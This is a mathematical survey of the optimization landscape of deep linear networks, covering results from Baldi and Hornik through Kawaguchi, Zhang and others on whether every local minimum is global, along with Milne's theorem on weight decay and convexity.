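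If $R$ could be any matrix, this would be ordinary linear regression, which is a convex problem. When $XX^{\top}$ is invertible, its solution is $R_*=YX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}$. But the network may not be able to reach $R_*$. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, and the rank of a product can't exceed that of any factor. The narrowest hidden layer has width $p$. If $p$ is smaller than both $d_x$ and $d_y$, this layer is a bottleneck that limits $R$ to rank at most $p$.

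Much of the theory runs through the $d_y\times d_y$ matrix

$$\Sigma=YX^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}XY^{\top}=(R_*X)(R_*X)^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in output space, and each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the regression's predictions along the corresponding direction.

Baldi and Hornik studied linear networks with one hidden layer in 1989. As Kawaguchi restates their result, they assumed that $XX^{\top}$ and $XY^{\top}$ are invertible, that $\Sigma$ has distinct eigenvalues, that inputs and outputs have the same dimension, and that the hidden layer is narrower than both. They proved that the loss is convex in either weight matrix when the other is fixed, and that every local minimum is global. The typical case is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer, so $Y=X$ and $R_*$ is the identity.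 The best $R$ projects the data onto the span of the eigenvectors of $XX^{\top}$ with the $p$ largest eigenvalues, which amounts to principal component analysis.

Baldi and Hornik also stated, without proof, that the main features of this landscape hold for networks with several hidden layers. Baldi and Lu proved the convexity part in 2012 but left the part about local minima open.

Kawaguchi shows that the informal argument Baldi gave for that part in 1989 is invalid. The argument was that splitting the deep network at its narrowest layer and multiplying together the matrices on each side gives a network with one hidden layer, which can represent exactly the same functions, so its local minima should match those of the deep network. But whether a point is a local minimum depends on which functions the network can reach by small changes of the weights, and a different factorization can change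 that. For example, $2w^2+w^3$ takes every real value as $w$ varies, and so does $g(a)=a$ as $a$ varies, but only the first has a local minimum, at $w=0$.

### The theorem

Kawaguchi's Theorem 2.3 assumes that $XX^{\top}$ and $XY^{\top}$ have full rank, that $d_y\le d_x$, and that $\Sigma$ has $d_y$ distinct eigenvalues. The number of hidden layers can be anything from one up, and their widths are arbitrary. The conclusions are:

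1. The loss is neither convex nor concave.
2. There are no poor local minima.
3. Apart from the global minima, all critical points are saddles.
4. If the product $W_H\cdots W_2$ has rank $p$, the Hessian at any saddle point has a negative eigenvalue.

Kawaguchi calls the conditions on the data realistic and easy to satisfy, and for many data sets they are. If two eigenvalues happen to be equal, a tiny change in the targets makes them distinct. Requiring $XX^{\top}$ to have full rank is more demanding, since it needs at least as many training examples as input dimensions. The condition $d_y\le d_x$ excludes networks whose output has more dimensions than their input.

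A corollary extends the four conclusions to ReLU networks, but only after averaging over random activations. Kawaguchi interprets the linear result to mean that, in practice, poor local minima in a deep nonlinear network can arise only from adding the activation function to the corresponding linear network. The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) is more cautious. It describes the results on linear networks as early evidence, "though not strong", that local minima in practical networks are global, and also calls them valuable for the techniques they produced.

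### A saddle where the Hessian vanishes

The fourth conclusion has a condition because deeper networks have saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. According to Kawaguchi's Corollary 2.4, all saddles are strict in networks with one hidden layer, but networks with two or more also have these degenerate saddles.

Three weights are enough to produce one. With one unit in every layer and a single example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is

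$$L(w_1,w_2,w_3)=\tfrac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2 .$$

The derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $-(1-w_1w_2w_3)\,w_2w_3$, and the other two have the same form. Differentiating again leaves at least one weight as a factor in every term, so the gradient and the entire Hessian are zero at the origin. The loss at $(t,t,t)$ is $\frac12(1-t^3)^2$, which is below $\frac12$ for small positive $t$ and above it for negative $t$, so the origin is a degenerate saddle. The loss falls slowly near the origin. Moving to $t=0.1$ lowers it by about 0.001, whereas the same step in the two-weight network with loss $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ lowers it by about 0.01.

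The remaining critical points are the points on the surface $w_1w_2w_3=1$, where the loss is zero, and the points where exactly two weights are zero. If the third weight is $c$, the eigenvalues at such a point are $c$, $-c$ and $0$, so it is a strict saddle. The condition in the fourth conclusion here is $w_2\neq0$. It holds at $(0,c,0)$ but fails at $(c,0,0)$ and $(0,0,c)$, so it is sufficient but not necessary for a saddle to be strict.

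These points also show a small error in the proof of the corollary. Kawaguchi sets every matrix except the last to zero, leaves the last one free, and concludes that the Hessian vanishes. With two hidden layers, $(0,0,c)$ is a counterexample. The last matrix must also be zero, and with that change the corollary holds.

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz published a second-order analysis of the critical points of deep linear networks in 2024. Lejay and colleagues consider the local classification of these points now well established, but know of no closed formula for all the critical weight matrices.

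### The product matrix at a critical point

Deep networks have degenerate saddles, so a proof that uses only gradients and Hessians can't succeed for them. Kawaguchi's proof first derives all it can from the second-order conditions, then perturbs the weights.

Let $G=(RX-Y)X^{\top}$. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $R$, as if $R$ were free. If $G=0$, then $R$ solves the regression problem, and the weights are certainly a global minimum. By the chain rule, the weights are a critical point exactly when

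$$(W_{H+1}\cdots W_{k+1})^{\top}\,G\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^{\top}=0\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,H+1,$$

where an empty product stands for the identity matrix.

Write $C=W_{H+1}\cdots W_2$ for everything after the first layer, so that $R=CW_1$. For $k=1$ the condition reads $C^{\top}G=0$. These are the equations of a least-squares problem for $W_1$, and solving them gives

$$R=P_C\,R_* ,$$

where $P_C$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $C$. At a critical point, then, the network computes the regression solution and drops the part of its output that lies outside some subspace.

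The condition for the last layer restricts the subspace. Following Baldi and Hornik, Kawaguchi deduces from it that $P_C\Sigma=\Sigma P_C$. If the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are distinct, only projections onto the span of some of its eigenvectors satisfy this equation. Substituting $R=P_CR_*$ into the loss gives

$$L=\tfrac12\Big(\|Y\|^2-\sum_{i\ \text{selected}}\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues that belong to the selected eigenvectors. No more than $p$ of them can be selected, because $C$ has rank at most $p$. The global minimum is itself a critical point, so it must select the $p$ largest eigenvalues, or all of them if $p\ge d_y$.

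An example with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs fits on a few lines. Let $X$ be the identity matrix and $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Then $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, and all of Kawaguchi's assumptions hold. The network can only represent matrices of rank 0 or 1. At a critical point $R$ is one of three matrices:

| Product $R$ | Selected eigenvalues | Loss |
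|---|---|---|
| $0$ | none | $5/2$ |
| $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ | $4$ | $1/2$ |

The proof must show that only the last row contains local minima.

### Conditions on the Hessian

At a local minimum the Hessian is positive semidefinite. Kawaguchi extracts two consequences.

The first comes from a general fact about such matrices: if the curvature along a direction $u$ is zero, then every mixed second derivative that involves $u$ is zero too. Otherwise some combination of $u$ with another direction would have negative curvature. Choose a change $N$ of the first matrix with $CN=0$. It leaves the product $R$ alone, so its curvature is zero. Its mixed second derivative with a change $M$ of a later matrix $W_k$ is the sum of the entries of $G$ multiplied by the corresponding entries of

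$$W_{k+1}^{+}\,M\,W_{k-1}\cdots W_2\,N,\qquad W_{k+1}^{+}=W_{H+1}\cdots W_{k+1}.$$

This has to vanish for every $M$ and every $N$ with $CN=0$. So for each $k\ge2$, either every row of $W_{k-1}\cdots W_2$ is a linear combination of rows of $C$, or $(W_{k+1}^{+})^{\top}G=0$.

The other consequence is that, unless $G=0$, the selected eigenvalues must be the largest ones. In the example, take the critical point with $R=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, where the last matrix is the column $(0,1)^{\top}$ and the first is the row $(0,1)$. Changing them to $(s,1)^{\top}$ and $(t,1)$ gives

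$$L=\tfrac12\big[(2-st)^2+s^2+t^2\big]=2+\tfrac12(s^2+t^2)-2st+\tfrac12s^2t^2 .$$

Along $s=t$ the loss is $2-s^2+\frac12s^4$, which initially decreases as $s$ moves away from 0, because the network's one available direction turns toward the eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. The same happens at any critical point that uses an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue and leaves out one with a larger eigenvalue, provided the product of the middle layers has enough rank to pass the change on.

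### Three cases by rank

The rest of the proof depends on the rank of $W_H\cdots W_2$, the product of all matrices except the first and the last.

Suppose it has full rank $p$ and the output is no wider than the narrowest hidden layer, so $d_y\le p$. The first condition with $k=H+1$, for which $W_{k+1}^{+}$ is the identity, implies that either $G=0$, which makes the point a global minimum, or the rows of $C$ span a space of dimension $p$. The second case is impossible if $d_y<p$, because $C$ has only $d_y$ rows. If $d_y=p$, the rows of $C$ are independent, so $C^{\top}G=0$ implies $G=0$.

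Suppose the rank is $p$ but $d_y>p$, so that the network may be unable to reach $R_*$. The same condition gives $G=0$ or a matrix $C$ of rank $p$. If $C$ has rank $p$, the critical point selects exactly $p$ eigenvalues. By the condition on eigenvalues, these are the $p$ largest, and the loss formula shows that the point is a global minimum. The arguments for these two cases use only the gradient and the Hessian, so at any other critical point with a full-rank middle product, the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue. This is the theorem's fourth conclusion. With one hidden layer, the middle product is empty and therefore the identity, so its rank is automatically $p$, which is why all saddles of shallow networks are strict.

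If the middle product has rank below $p$, the Hessian conditions no longer suffice. Kawaguchi handles this case by using the fact that any point close enough to a local minimum, with the same loss, is also a local minimum. One can therefore move the weights slightly without changing the loss and apply the conditions again at the new point.

Such stretches exist because low-rank matrices can be changed in some directions without changing the loss. If $C$ has rank below $\min(p,d_y)$, some combinations of units in the first hidden layer have no influence on the output. An arbitrarily small change to $W_1$ in those combinations can raise its rank to at least $\min(p,d_y)$ without changing $R$. The first Hessian condition and the full rank of $XY^{\top}$ imply that some combinations of the outputs of $W_2$ also have no influence on the network's output, so a small change to $W_2$ can raise the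 rank of $W_2W_1$ without affecting the loss. Kawaguchi continues in this way up to $W_H$. At the last matrix, which has no layers after it, the condition permits only $G=0$ or a matrix $C$ of sufficient rank. In both cases the new point is a global minimum, and since the loss never changed, the original point was one too.

On the three-weight loss, the procedure takes two steps. Suppose the origin were a local minimum. Moving first $w_1$ and then $w_2$ to a small $\epsilon$ leaves the loss at $\frac12$, so the point $(\epsilon,\epsilon,0)$ would also have to be a local minimum. But the derivative with respect to $w_3$ is $-\epsilon^2$ there, so the point isn't critical, and the origin is therefore not a local minimum.

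### Why there are no local maxima

To prove that a critical point is a saddle point, one must show that it is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. Kawaguchi rules out local maxima with another induction over the layers, and Lejay and colleagues do so by rescaling the weights. A shorter proof uses Milne's observation that the loss is subharmonic. A smooth function is subharmonic if the trace of its Hessian, the sum of its unmixed second derivatives, is nowhere negative.

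When all matrices but $W_k$ stay fixed, the loss is a convex quadratic function of $W_k$. Adding up the diagonal entries of the Hessian gives

$$\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2L=\sum_{k=1}^{H+1}\|W_{H+1}\cdots W_{k+1}\|^2\;\|W_{k-1}\cdots W_1X\|^2\;\ge\;0 .$$

The average of a subharmonic function over a small sphere is at least its value at the centre. At a local maximum, no value on the sphere exceeds the value at the centre, so they all equal it, and the function is constant nearby. The loss is a polynomial in the weights, and a polynomial that is constant on a small ball is constant everywhere. The loss therefore has no local maxima unless it is constant, and the only condition needed on the data to rule that out is that $X$ is not zero.

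### Removing the conditions on the data

A year later, Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, replaced the case analysis with a comparison between the deep network and a shallow problem. The shallow problem is to minimize $\|RX-Y\|^2$ over matrices $R$ whose rank is at most the width of the network's narrowest layer, counting input and output. They proved that this problem has no poor local minima if $X$ has full row rank, and that if $Y$ does too, every local minimum of the deep network attains the value of a local minimum of the shallow problem. The argument no longer requires distinct eigenvalues or the condition $d_y\le d_x$.

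The second of these proofs fills the gap in the informal argument of 1989. Lu and Kawaguchi first move to a nearby local minimum that has the same loss and where $R$ has the largest rank the network allows. There, every matrix of permitted rank close to $R$ is a product of weight matrices close to the current ones. Any small change in $R$ that lowered the loss could therefore be made by a small change in the weights.

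Zhang (2019), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, dropped the remaining conditions. Zhang splits the network at its narrowest layer, as Baldi had, and proves for any convex differentiable loss that the deep network has poor local minima only if the network with one hidden layer of that width has them. At a poor local minimum, both halves must have full rank. Any small change to a half can then be made by slightly changing just one of its matrices, so the poor minimum persists when each half is merged into a single matrix. For the squared loss, Zhang combines this with an existing theorem that linear networks with one hidden layer have no poor local minima, whatever the data. Deep linear networks of any widths therefore have no poor local minima for any $X$ and $Y$.

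This conflicts with a claim by Nouiehed and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Learning Deep Models*. Their first version proves the case of one hidden layer without conditions on the data, but maintains that for deeper networks $Y$ must have full rank. The supposed counterexample has two inputs, two hidden layers of one unit each and two outputs, with $X$ the identity and

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=0,\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

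The loss there is $\frac12$ and the global minimum is 0, but the point is not a local minimum. Changing the weights to $W_3=(1,t)^{\top}$, $W_2=t^2$ and $W_1=(1,t)$ gives the loss $\frac12(1-t^4+2t^6+t^8)$, which is below $\frac12$ for every small nonzero $t$. The descent is easy to overlook because it is only of fourth order in $t$. The example is consistent with Zhang's theorem.

Lejay and colleagues returned to the squared loss in November 2026. They assume only that $XX^{\top}$ is invertible. (They store examples as rows, so in their notation $X$ has full column rank.) For the absence of poor local minima this is a stronger assumption than Zhang's. Their paper adds a geometric picture, with explicit downhill paths from each critical point to the global minimum. The paths rotate a selected eigenvector toward one with a larger eigenvalue. In the example with $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, rotating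 the selected direction by an angle $\theta$ away from the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 gives

$$L=\tfrac12(4-3\sin^2\theta),$$

which falls steadily from 2 to $\frac12$. If a critical point selects fewer eigenvectors than the network allows, the path gradually adds more.

These are paths of product matrices, so the proof still has to lift them to paths of weights. Lejay and colleagues treat this step very briefly, but it isn't automatic. At the point from Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, their path would increase only the lower right entry of $R$. No weights close to the given ones produce such a product, because $W_3$ would have to be a multiple of $(0,1)^{\top}$. A different path does lower the loss there. The theorem on local minima doesn't depend on the lifting step, because Zhang's perturbation argument avoids it.

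### Other loss functions

The result extends to other losses if the network has no bottleneck. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, assume that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or every hidden layer is at least as wide as the output. They prove that every local minimum is then global for any convex differentiable loss, including cross-entropy, with no condition on the data.

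Their proof is short enough to give in full for one hidden layer. Write the loss as $f(W_2W_1)$, and suppose the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. (The other case follows by transposing the matrices.) At a local minimum both partial gradients vanish:

$$\nabla f\,W_1^{\top}=0,\qquad W_2^{\top}\,\nabla f=0 .$$

If the columns of $W_1$ are linearly independent, the first equation gives $\nabla f=0$. If they are not, the rows of $W_1$ are linearly dependent, so some nonzero vector $u$ satisfies $u^{\top}W_1=0$. We replace $W_2$ by $W_2+\delta\,zu^{\top}$, where $\delta$ is small and $z$ is any vector. The product $W_2W_1$ doesn't change, so the new point is also a local minimum and must satisfy the same equations. Subtracting the old second equation from the new one gives $u\,z^{\top}\nabla f=0$. Since $z$ was arbitrary, $\nabla f=0$. If $f$ is convex, the point is therefore a global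 minimum. Deeper networks require the same step once for each layer.

Laurent and von Brecht also show that differentiability is indispensable. Take one input, one hidden unit and two outputs $x$ and $y$, and the convex function

$$f(x,y)=|x|+\max(0,1-y)-1 ,$$

whose minimum is $-1$. Set $W_1=0$ and $W_2=(1,0)^{\top}$. The output is $(0,0)$ and $f=0$. After small changes, $W_2$ still points almost along the $x$-axis, so $|y|\le\frac12|x|$ and

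$$f=|x|-y\ge\tfrac12|x|\ge0 .$$

The point is a poor local minimum. Increasing $y$ alone would lower $f$, but this requires first turning $W_2$ a long way. Any small change to the weights that increases $y$ also makes $x$ nonzero, and because of the kink in $|x|$, this raises $f$ by more than the increase in $y$ lowers it. If $|x|$ were replaced by a smooth function, a very small $x$ would raise $f$ by a negligible amount, and small changes to the weights could lower $f$.

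Convexity matters for a similar reason. The function $x^2-y^2$ has a saddle at the origin, but at the same weights the network can only reach outputs with $|y|\le\frac12|x|$, so the saddle becomes a local minimum. Depth can thus create a local minimum that the original function lacks, unless the function is convex and differentiable and there is no bottleneck.

With a bottleneck, the absence of poor local minima depends on which convex loss is used. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, distinguish the set of linear maps a network can represent from the way its weights parametrize them. A critical point is "pure" if the map it represents is already critical within that set, and "spurious" if it is critical only because of the parametrization. The origin of $\frac12(1-vw)^2$ is spurious, since the one-matrix loss $\frac12(1-z)^2$ has slope $-1$ at $z=0$. Trager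 and colleagues prove that under a convex loss every poor local minimum is pure. Without a bottleneck, the set contains all matrices of the right size and is convex, so a smooth convex loss has no poor minima on it. With a bottleneck, the set consists of the matrices of limited rank, which is curved and has singular points. The squared loss still has no poor minima on this set, but other smooth convex losses can have many.

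A small change to the earlier example produces one. Keep $X$ as the identity, $Y=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and one hidden unit, but count squared errors three times wherever the target is zero. Near $R=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, with the weights $(s,1)^{\top}$ and $(t,1)$, the loss becomes

$$L=2+\tfrac32(s^2+t^2)-2st+\tfrac12s^2t^2\ \ge\ 2 .$$

The inequality still holds after small changes to the two weights equal to 1. The old saddle has become a local minimum with loss 2, although $R=\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ still achieves $\frac12$. To get there, the network has to rotate its only available direction, which produces errors on the zero targets along the way. These errors now increase the loss by more than the rotation otherwise reduces it. The loss is still smooth, convex and quadratic, and the only change is that it no longer weights all errors equally.

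The table compares the conditions. In the column for widths, "no bottleneck" means that the narrowest layer is the input or the output.

| Result | Loss | Widths | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldi and Hornik, 1989 | Squared | One hidden layer, narrower than input and output, $d_x=d_y$ | $XX^{\top}$, $XY^{\top}$ invertible, $\Sigma$ with distinct eigenvalues | Local minima are global |
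| Kawaguchi, 2016 | Squared | Any hidden widths, $d_y\le d_x$ | $XX^{\top}$, $XY^{\top}$ of full rank, $\Sigma$ with distinct eigenvalues | Local minima are global, other critical points are saddles, strict if $W_H\cdots W_2$ has rank $p$ |
| Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017 | Squared | Any | $X$, $Y$ of full row rank | Local minima are global |
| Laurent and von Brecht, 2017 | Convex, differentiable | No bottleneck | Any | Local minima are global |
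| Zhang, 2019 | Squared | Any | Any | Local minima are global |
| Zhang, 2019 | Convex, differentiable | Any | Any | Poor minima only if the network with one hidden layer has them |
| Trager and colleagues, 2019 | Smooth, convex | Bottleneck | Depends on the loss | Poor minima can occur |
| Lejay and colleagues, 2026 | Squared | Any | $XX^{\top}$ invertible | Critical points are global minima or saddles with a downhill path |

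### The minima are global but degenerate

All these theorems concern the loss at a local minimum. They don't imply that the Hessian is positive definite there, and under Kawaguchi's assumptions it never is. The product $R$ at a global minimum is not zero, so neither $W_1$ nor $W_2$ is zero. Multiplying $W_1$ by a number $c$ close to 1 and dividing $W_2$ by $c$ leaves the product and the loss unchanged, so every minimum lies on a curve of equally good minima, and its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. At the minimum $(1,1,1)$ of the three-weight loss, for instance, all nine entries of the Hessian are 1, and its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0.

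The global minima need not form a single connected set. Trager and colleagues count the connected pieces of the set of weights that produce a given matrix $R$. If $R$ has the largest rank the network allows, there are $2^b$ pieces, where $b$ is the number of hidden layers whose width equals the smallest width in the network, including the input and output layers. If $R$ has lower rank, there is one piece. For $vw=1$ the formula gives two pieces, the branches of the hyperbola. For $w_1w_2w_3=1$ it gives four, one for each choice of signs with a positive product. If each hidden layer had two units instead of one, the minima would form one connected set.

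## Milne: with weight decay the loss is strongly convex in pieces

The minima of deep linear networks are degenerate because layers can be rescaled without changing the network's output. With weight decay, such rescaling generally changes the loss, because the penalty depends on the size of each matrix. Milne's theorem, first circulated in 2018 and revised in 2019, shows that weight decay makes the Hessian positive definite in part of weight space. The theorem applies to ReLU networks of any depth and does not assume random activations.

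The theorem covers fully connected networks without biases. There are $H$ hidden layers, weight matrices $W_0,\dots,W_H$ and one output. With inputs $a_i$ and targets $f(a_i)$, the training error and the regularized loss are

$$\ell(W)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(a_i)-y(a_i,W)\big)^2,\qquad \ell_\lambda(W)=\ell(W)+\frac\lambda2\|W\|^2 .$$

### How negative the curvature can get

The penalty adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian of $\ell$, so $\ell_\lambda$ curves upward in every direction wherever those eigenvalues all exceed $-\lambda$. The task is to find where this holds.

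Within one activation pattern, move the weights in a direction $X=(X_0,\dots,X_H)$, and write $\dot y_i$ and $\ddot y_i$ for the first two derivatives of the output on input $a_i$ along the way. With the errors $e_i=y(a_i,W)-f(a_i)$, the second derivative of the training error is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\dot y_i^{\,2}+e_i\,\ddot y_i\big).$$

The squared term is never negative. Any downward curvature has to come from $e_i\ddot y_i$, which is small when the errors are small.

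To bound $\ddot y_i$, differentiate the product of weight matrices and switches twice. This replaces two of the $H+1$ weight matrices by the corresponding parts of $X$ and leaves the other $H-1$ alone. There are $H(H+1)$ ordered ways to choose the two. Let $\|W\|_*$ be the largest factor by which any of the weight matrices can stretch a vector, and let no input be longer than $r$. Then each term is at most $r\|W\|_*^{H-1}\|X\|^2$. The average size of the errors is at most $\sqrt{2\ell(W)}$. Putting these together gives Milne's Lemma 3:

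$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\Big|_{t=0}\ell(W+tX)\ \ge\ -\sqrt2\,H(H+1)\,r\,\ell(W)^{1/2}\,\|W\|_*^{H-1}\,\|X\|^2 .$$

The bound holds whichever units are on, because switching units off can't lengthen a vector. Milne therefore doesn't need to average over activations, unlike Choromanska and Kawaguchi. The data enter the bound only through $r$ and the training error, so it needs no assumptions about their distribution, their rank or the independence of the inputs.

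### The region and the theorem

The negative curvature is weaker than $\lambda$ in the region

$$U(\lambda)=\Big\{W:\ \ell(W)^{1/2}\,\|W\|_*^{H-1}<\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt2\,H(H+1)\,r}\Big\}.$$

If the left side is less than the same fraction with $\lambda$ replaced by $\lambda-\theta$, for some $\theta>0$, then every eigenvalue of the Hessian of $\ell_\lambda$ is at least $\theta$. This uniform lower bound makes $\ell_\lambda$ strongly convex on each piece separately, with the same constant $\theta$ for all pieces.

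Strong convexity in pieces is weaker than strong convexity. For example, a single ReLU with weight $w$, input 1 and target 1 has the loss $\frac12(1-\max(0,w))^2+\frac\lambda2w^2$. Both pieces are parabolas that open upward. But the slope drops from $0$ to $-1$ as $w$ increases through $0$, so the whole function isn't convex.

Milne nevertheless shows that in $U$, every critical point where $\ell_\lambda$ is differentiable is an isolated local minimum, and that every local minimum is isolated, even one on a boundary between pieces. Suppose $\ell_\lambda$ is differentiable at a critical point $W$, and some nearby point $W'$ has a loss no higher than $W$ does. At each point on the straight line from $W'$ to $W$, the loss equals one of the strongly convex functions that meet at $W$, and these all have the same value at $W$. A strongly convex function that starts no higher than it ends stays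 strictly below its final value in between. The loss must therefore have a positive slope as the line reaches $W$, which contradicts the zero gradient there. If $W$ is instead a local minimum on a boundary, the gradient may not exist, but by the same argument a nearby point with equal loss would imply points of lower loss arbitrarily close to $W$, which is impossible at a local minimum.

For linear networks, if every hidden layer has at least two units, $\ell_\lambda$ has no critical points in $U$ other than $W=0$. The proof uses the fact that any critical point in $U$ must be isolated. Applying a small rotation to a hidden layer's output and undoing it in the next layer changes the weights but not the network's output or the penalty, so a non-zero critical point can't be isolated.

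Milne offers the theorem as a partial answer to the COLT open problem about the spin-glass model because, like the spin-glass result, it limits the number of downhill directions at critical points below some threshold of the loss, in this case to zero. How fully it answers the problem depends on which critical points $U$ contains.

### Rescaling one layer

Let $W$ be a local minimum of $\ell_\lambda$ and multiply a single matrix $W_k$ by $1+s$, with $s$ small. Because $\max(0,cx)=c\max(0,x)$ for positive $c$, no unit switches on or off, and the output simply becomes $(1+s)\,y$. The loss is therefore a quadratic function of $s$, even if $W$ lies on a boundary between pieces. Its derivative must vanish at $s=0$, which gives

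$$\lambda\|W_k\|^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(a_i)-y(a_i,W)\big)\,y(a_i,W).$$

The right side is the same for every layer, so all the matrices have the same norm $c$ (the root of the sum of squared entries). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most $\sqrt{2\ell(W)}$ times the largest output. That output is at most $r$ times the product of the stretching factors of all $H+1$ matrices. Two of these factors are at most $c$ each and the others at most $\|W\|_*$, so

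$$\lambda c^2\le\sqrt2\,r\,\ell(W)^{1/2}\,\|W\|_*^{H-1}c^2 .$$

Unless all the weights are zero, we can divide by $c^2$:

$$\lambda\le\sqrt2\,r\,\ell(W)^{1/2}\,\|W\|_*^{H-1}.$$

Inside $U$, however, the right side is less than $\lambda/(H(H+1))$, which is at most $\lambda/2$. This is a contradiction, so the only local minimum that $U$ can contain is $W=0$, the network that outputs zero for every input. The same calculation applies to differentiable critical points, so Milne's two conclusions are correct but apply to at most one point.

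This is because weight decay always pulls the weights of a non-zero network toward zero, and at a minimum some remaining training error has to balance that pull. $U$ consists of the weights whose training error is too small to balance it.

The factor $H(H+1)$ in Lemma 3 can be reduced to $H$, but this does not rescue the theorem. The smaller factor suffices because summing $\|X_i\|\,\|X_j\|$ over all pairs of different layers gives at most $H\|X\|^2$. This enlarges the region, but inside the larger region the right side is still below $\lambda/H$, and the contradiction remains for every $H\ge1$.

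The rescaling trick is familiar. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, use it to show that weight decay balances the sizes of the layers at a global minimum, and they point out that ReLU networks have the same invariance. Rescaling also applies more widely than the rotation argument, because a positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged. Milne remarks that rotations may not work in a nonlinear network because the switches interfere with them.

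### The two-weight loss with weight decay

The smallest example makes all of this concrete. Add weight decay to the two-weight loss:

$$\tfrac12(1-vw)^2+\tfrac\lambda2(v^2+w^2),\qquad 0<\lambda<1 .$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $(1-vw)w=\lambda v$ and $(1-vw)v=\lambda w$. Besides the origin, the solutions are $v=w=\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. These two points replace the hyperbola of minima. At each of them the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and $1-2\lambda$ off it. Its eigenvalues are $2-2\lambda$, along $(1,1)$, and $2\lambda$, along $(1,-1)$, so the minima are non-degenerate.

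The minima are also outside $U$. Their training error is $\frac12\lambda^2$, but with $H=1$ and $r=1$ every point in $U$ has training error below $\frac18\lambda^2$. For $\lambda=0.1$, the minima lie on the curve $vw=0.9$, and $U$ is the band $0.95<vw<1.05$ around the old hyperbola $vw=1$. The loss is strongly convex throughout this band but has no minimum in it. At $(1,1)$, for example, the gradient is $(0.1,\,0.1)$, so gradient descent moves toward smaller weights and leaves the band.

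Lemma 3 does not cover these minima because it assumes the worst case in every direction. The error at the minimum is $-\lambda$. Along $(1,1)$, scaled to length one, the term $e\ddot y$ equals $-\lambda$, but the squared term that the lemma discards is $2(1-\lambda)$ and outweighs it. Along $(1,-1)$, the squared term is zero and $e\ddot y$ is $+\lambda$, which adds to the curvature. Even with the better constant, the lemma takes $e\ddot y$ to be $-\lambda$ in both directions, which cancels all the curvature from the penalty.

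Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out the eigenvalues for a chain of $L$ single weights. In the normalization used here, every non-zero global minimum has all its weights equal in size, say to $w$, and the eigenvalues are $2\lambda$, repeated $L-1$ times, and

$$L\,w^{2L-2}-(L-2)\lambda .$$

For $L=2$ these are the two values above. For three weights with target 1 and $\lambda=0.1$, a minimum lies near $(0.964,\,0.964,\,0.964)$, with eigenvalues $0.2$, $0.2$ and about $2.49$. At such minima $\ell^{1/2}\|W\|_*^{H-1}$ equals $\lambda/\sqrt2$. This is $H(H+1)$ times the bound that defines $U$ (2 times for two weights and 6 times for three), so the minima lie outside $U$.

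These chains behave well only because they have one unit per layer. In wider linear networks, Milne's rotations connect every non-zero critical point to other critical points, and *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018) gives an explicit curve of flat minima that remains under ordinary weight decay.

### What remains inside the region

$U$ still contains every point with zero training error. There the Hessian of $\ell$, where it exists, has no negative eigenvalues anyway, so adding $\lambda$ makes it positive definite at once. Milne's contribution is to say how far this extends: among weights with $\|W\|_*\le R$, it holds wherever

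$$\ell(W)<\frac{\lambda^2}{2H^2(H+1)^2r^2R^{2(H-1)}} .$$

A zero-error point is a global minimum of $\ell$, but the gradient of $\ell_\lambda$ there is $\lambda W$. So the theorem describes the curvature of the regularized loss around minima of the unregularized loss $\ell$.

With two or more hidden layers, $U$ also contains a neighbourhood of the origin, and the origin is a local minimum. As in the three-weight loss, the Hessian of the training error vanishes there, so the Hessian of $\ell_\lambda$ is $\lambda$ times the identity. Ziyin and colleagues proved the same for deep linear networks and noted that this minimum is often a poor one. In the three-weight example with $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is $0.5$ at the origin and about $0.145$ at the minimum near $(0.964,\,0.964,\,0.964)$. By Kamber and Parhi's formula, the origin, which is the only minimum in $U$, has a higher loss than the other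 minimum when $\lambda$ is below about $0.40$.

Gradient descent can end up at the trivial solution. Ziyin and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 units from a standard random initialization. When the inputs and targets were only weakly correlated, both networks stayed at the trivial solution, while linear regression did better.

Milne describes $U$ as containing, under some conditions, all global minimizers of $\ell_\lambda$. The condition, in Lemma 4, is that the lowest value of the regularized loss is below

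$$\frac{\lambda^{1+1/H}}{2\,(H(H+1)\,r)^{2/H}} .$$

Since that lowest value is at most $\ell(0)$, a large enough $\lambda$ always satisfies the condition. But if all global minimizers are in $U$, the scaling inequality implies that $W=0$ is the only one. Lemma 4 therefore applies only when the penalty is so strong that setting every weight to zero is optimal.

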